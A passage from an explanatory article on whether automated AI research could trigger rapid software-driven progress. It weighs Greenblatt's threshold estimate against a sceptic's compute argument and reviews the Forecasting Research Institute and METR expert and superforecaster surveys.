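The result, 0.90, is just below the threshold of 1. It falls to 0.72 if researchers would slow down by a factor of 3 instead of 2.5. Greenblatt also came to think that doubling algorithmic efficiency might be equivalent to roughly quadrupling AI labour, because it makes models more capable as well as cheaper to run. That would raise the result to 1.80.

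An even chance is a reasonable summary of inputs that can fall on either side of the threshold. It is close to the 49% of draws in which Tadepalli's simulation met both of its conditions, but this doesn't confirm the estimate, because the two calculations share some uncertain trends. The poll answers are the weakest part of the estimate, because a researcher may have a fair idea of how to work with a tenth of the compute, but not with the tiny fraction that each member of a huge AI workforce would have.

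A sceptic in the same discussion thought Greenblatt's probability was much too high. AI has progressed because hardware, spending and algorithms have all grown together. Hardware production has always grown more slowly than algorithms have improved, so existing trends already include that difference. The sceptic saw no reason for algorithms to pull further ahead of the other inputs just when AI becomes very powerful.

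If AI research were automated, software might keep advancing quickly without more compute, because better algorithms would add to the research workforce. But sceptics are right that there is no historical example of software advancing quickly for long while compute stood still. The two sides disagree mainly about whether a vast increase in research labour could make up for the missing compute, and past trends can't settle that question.

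### Forecasts that events can check

Most of these judgements have no deadline, so nobody can score them. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research* includes a forecast that can be scored. In late 2025 the institute asked a panel of experts how well AI would do on a set of very hard programming problems. The median expert expected 14% accuracy in 2026 and 33% by the end of 2030. GPT-5.2 reached 33% soon after the survey closed.

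A reader pointed out that 33% was five problems out of 15, and that earlier models had already solved three between them. The advance was therefore smaller than it looked, but the experts had still expected it to take about five years. This doesn't necessarily mean they also underestimate the chance of an intelligence explosion, because AI can improve faster than expected at programming without removing the delays from experiments.

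METR (2025) and the same institute ran a small pilot survey on whether AI progress would accelerate. They asked eight AI forecasting experts and ten superforecasters, who are people with outstanding records in forecasting contests, how likely it was that AI would make as much progress in some two-year period before 2029 as it did in the six years from 2018 to 2024. They measured progress in effective compute, which combines growth in hardware with gains in algorithms. The experts' median estimate was 20% and the superforecasters' was 8%.

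Both groups thought a large acceleration in physical compute was unlikely and expected any speed-up to come mainly from improvements after a model's initial training. Their answers are therefore mostly about software, although the question did not hold the supply of chips constant.

The participants also gave probabilities assuming that AI had outperformed human researchers on month-long open-ended projects. The superforecasters' median rose to 18%, while the experts' hardly changed, at 20.5%. The expert forecasters thought a threefold acceleration would be more likely than not if a panel of experts agreed that AI could replace human researchers, but some superforecasters remained much more doubtful. With eight people in a group, the median can move a lot if one or two of them change their minds.

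These forecasts also date from before AI led any substantial share of research. The last two-year period that could count begins in January 2027.
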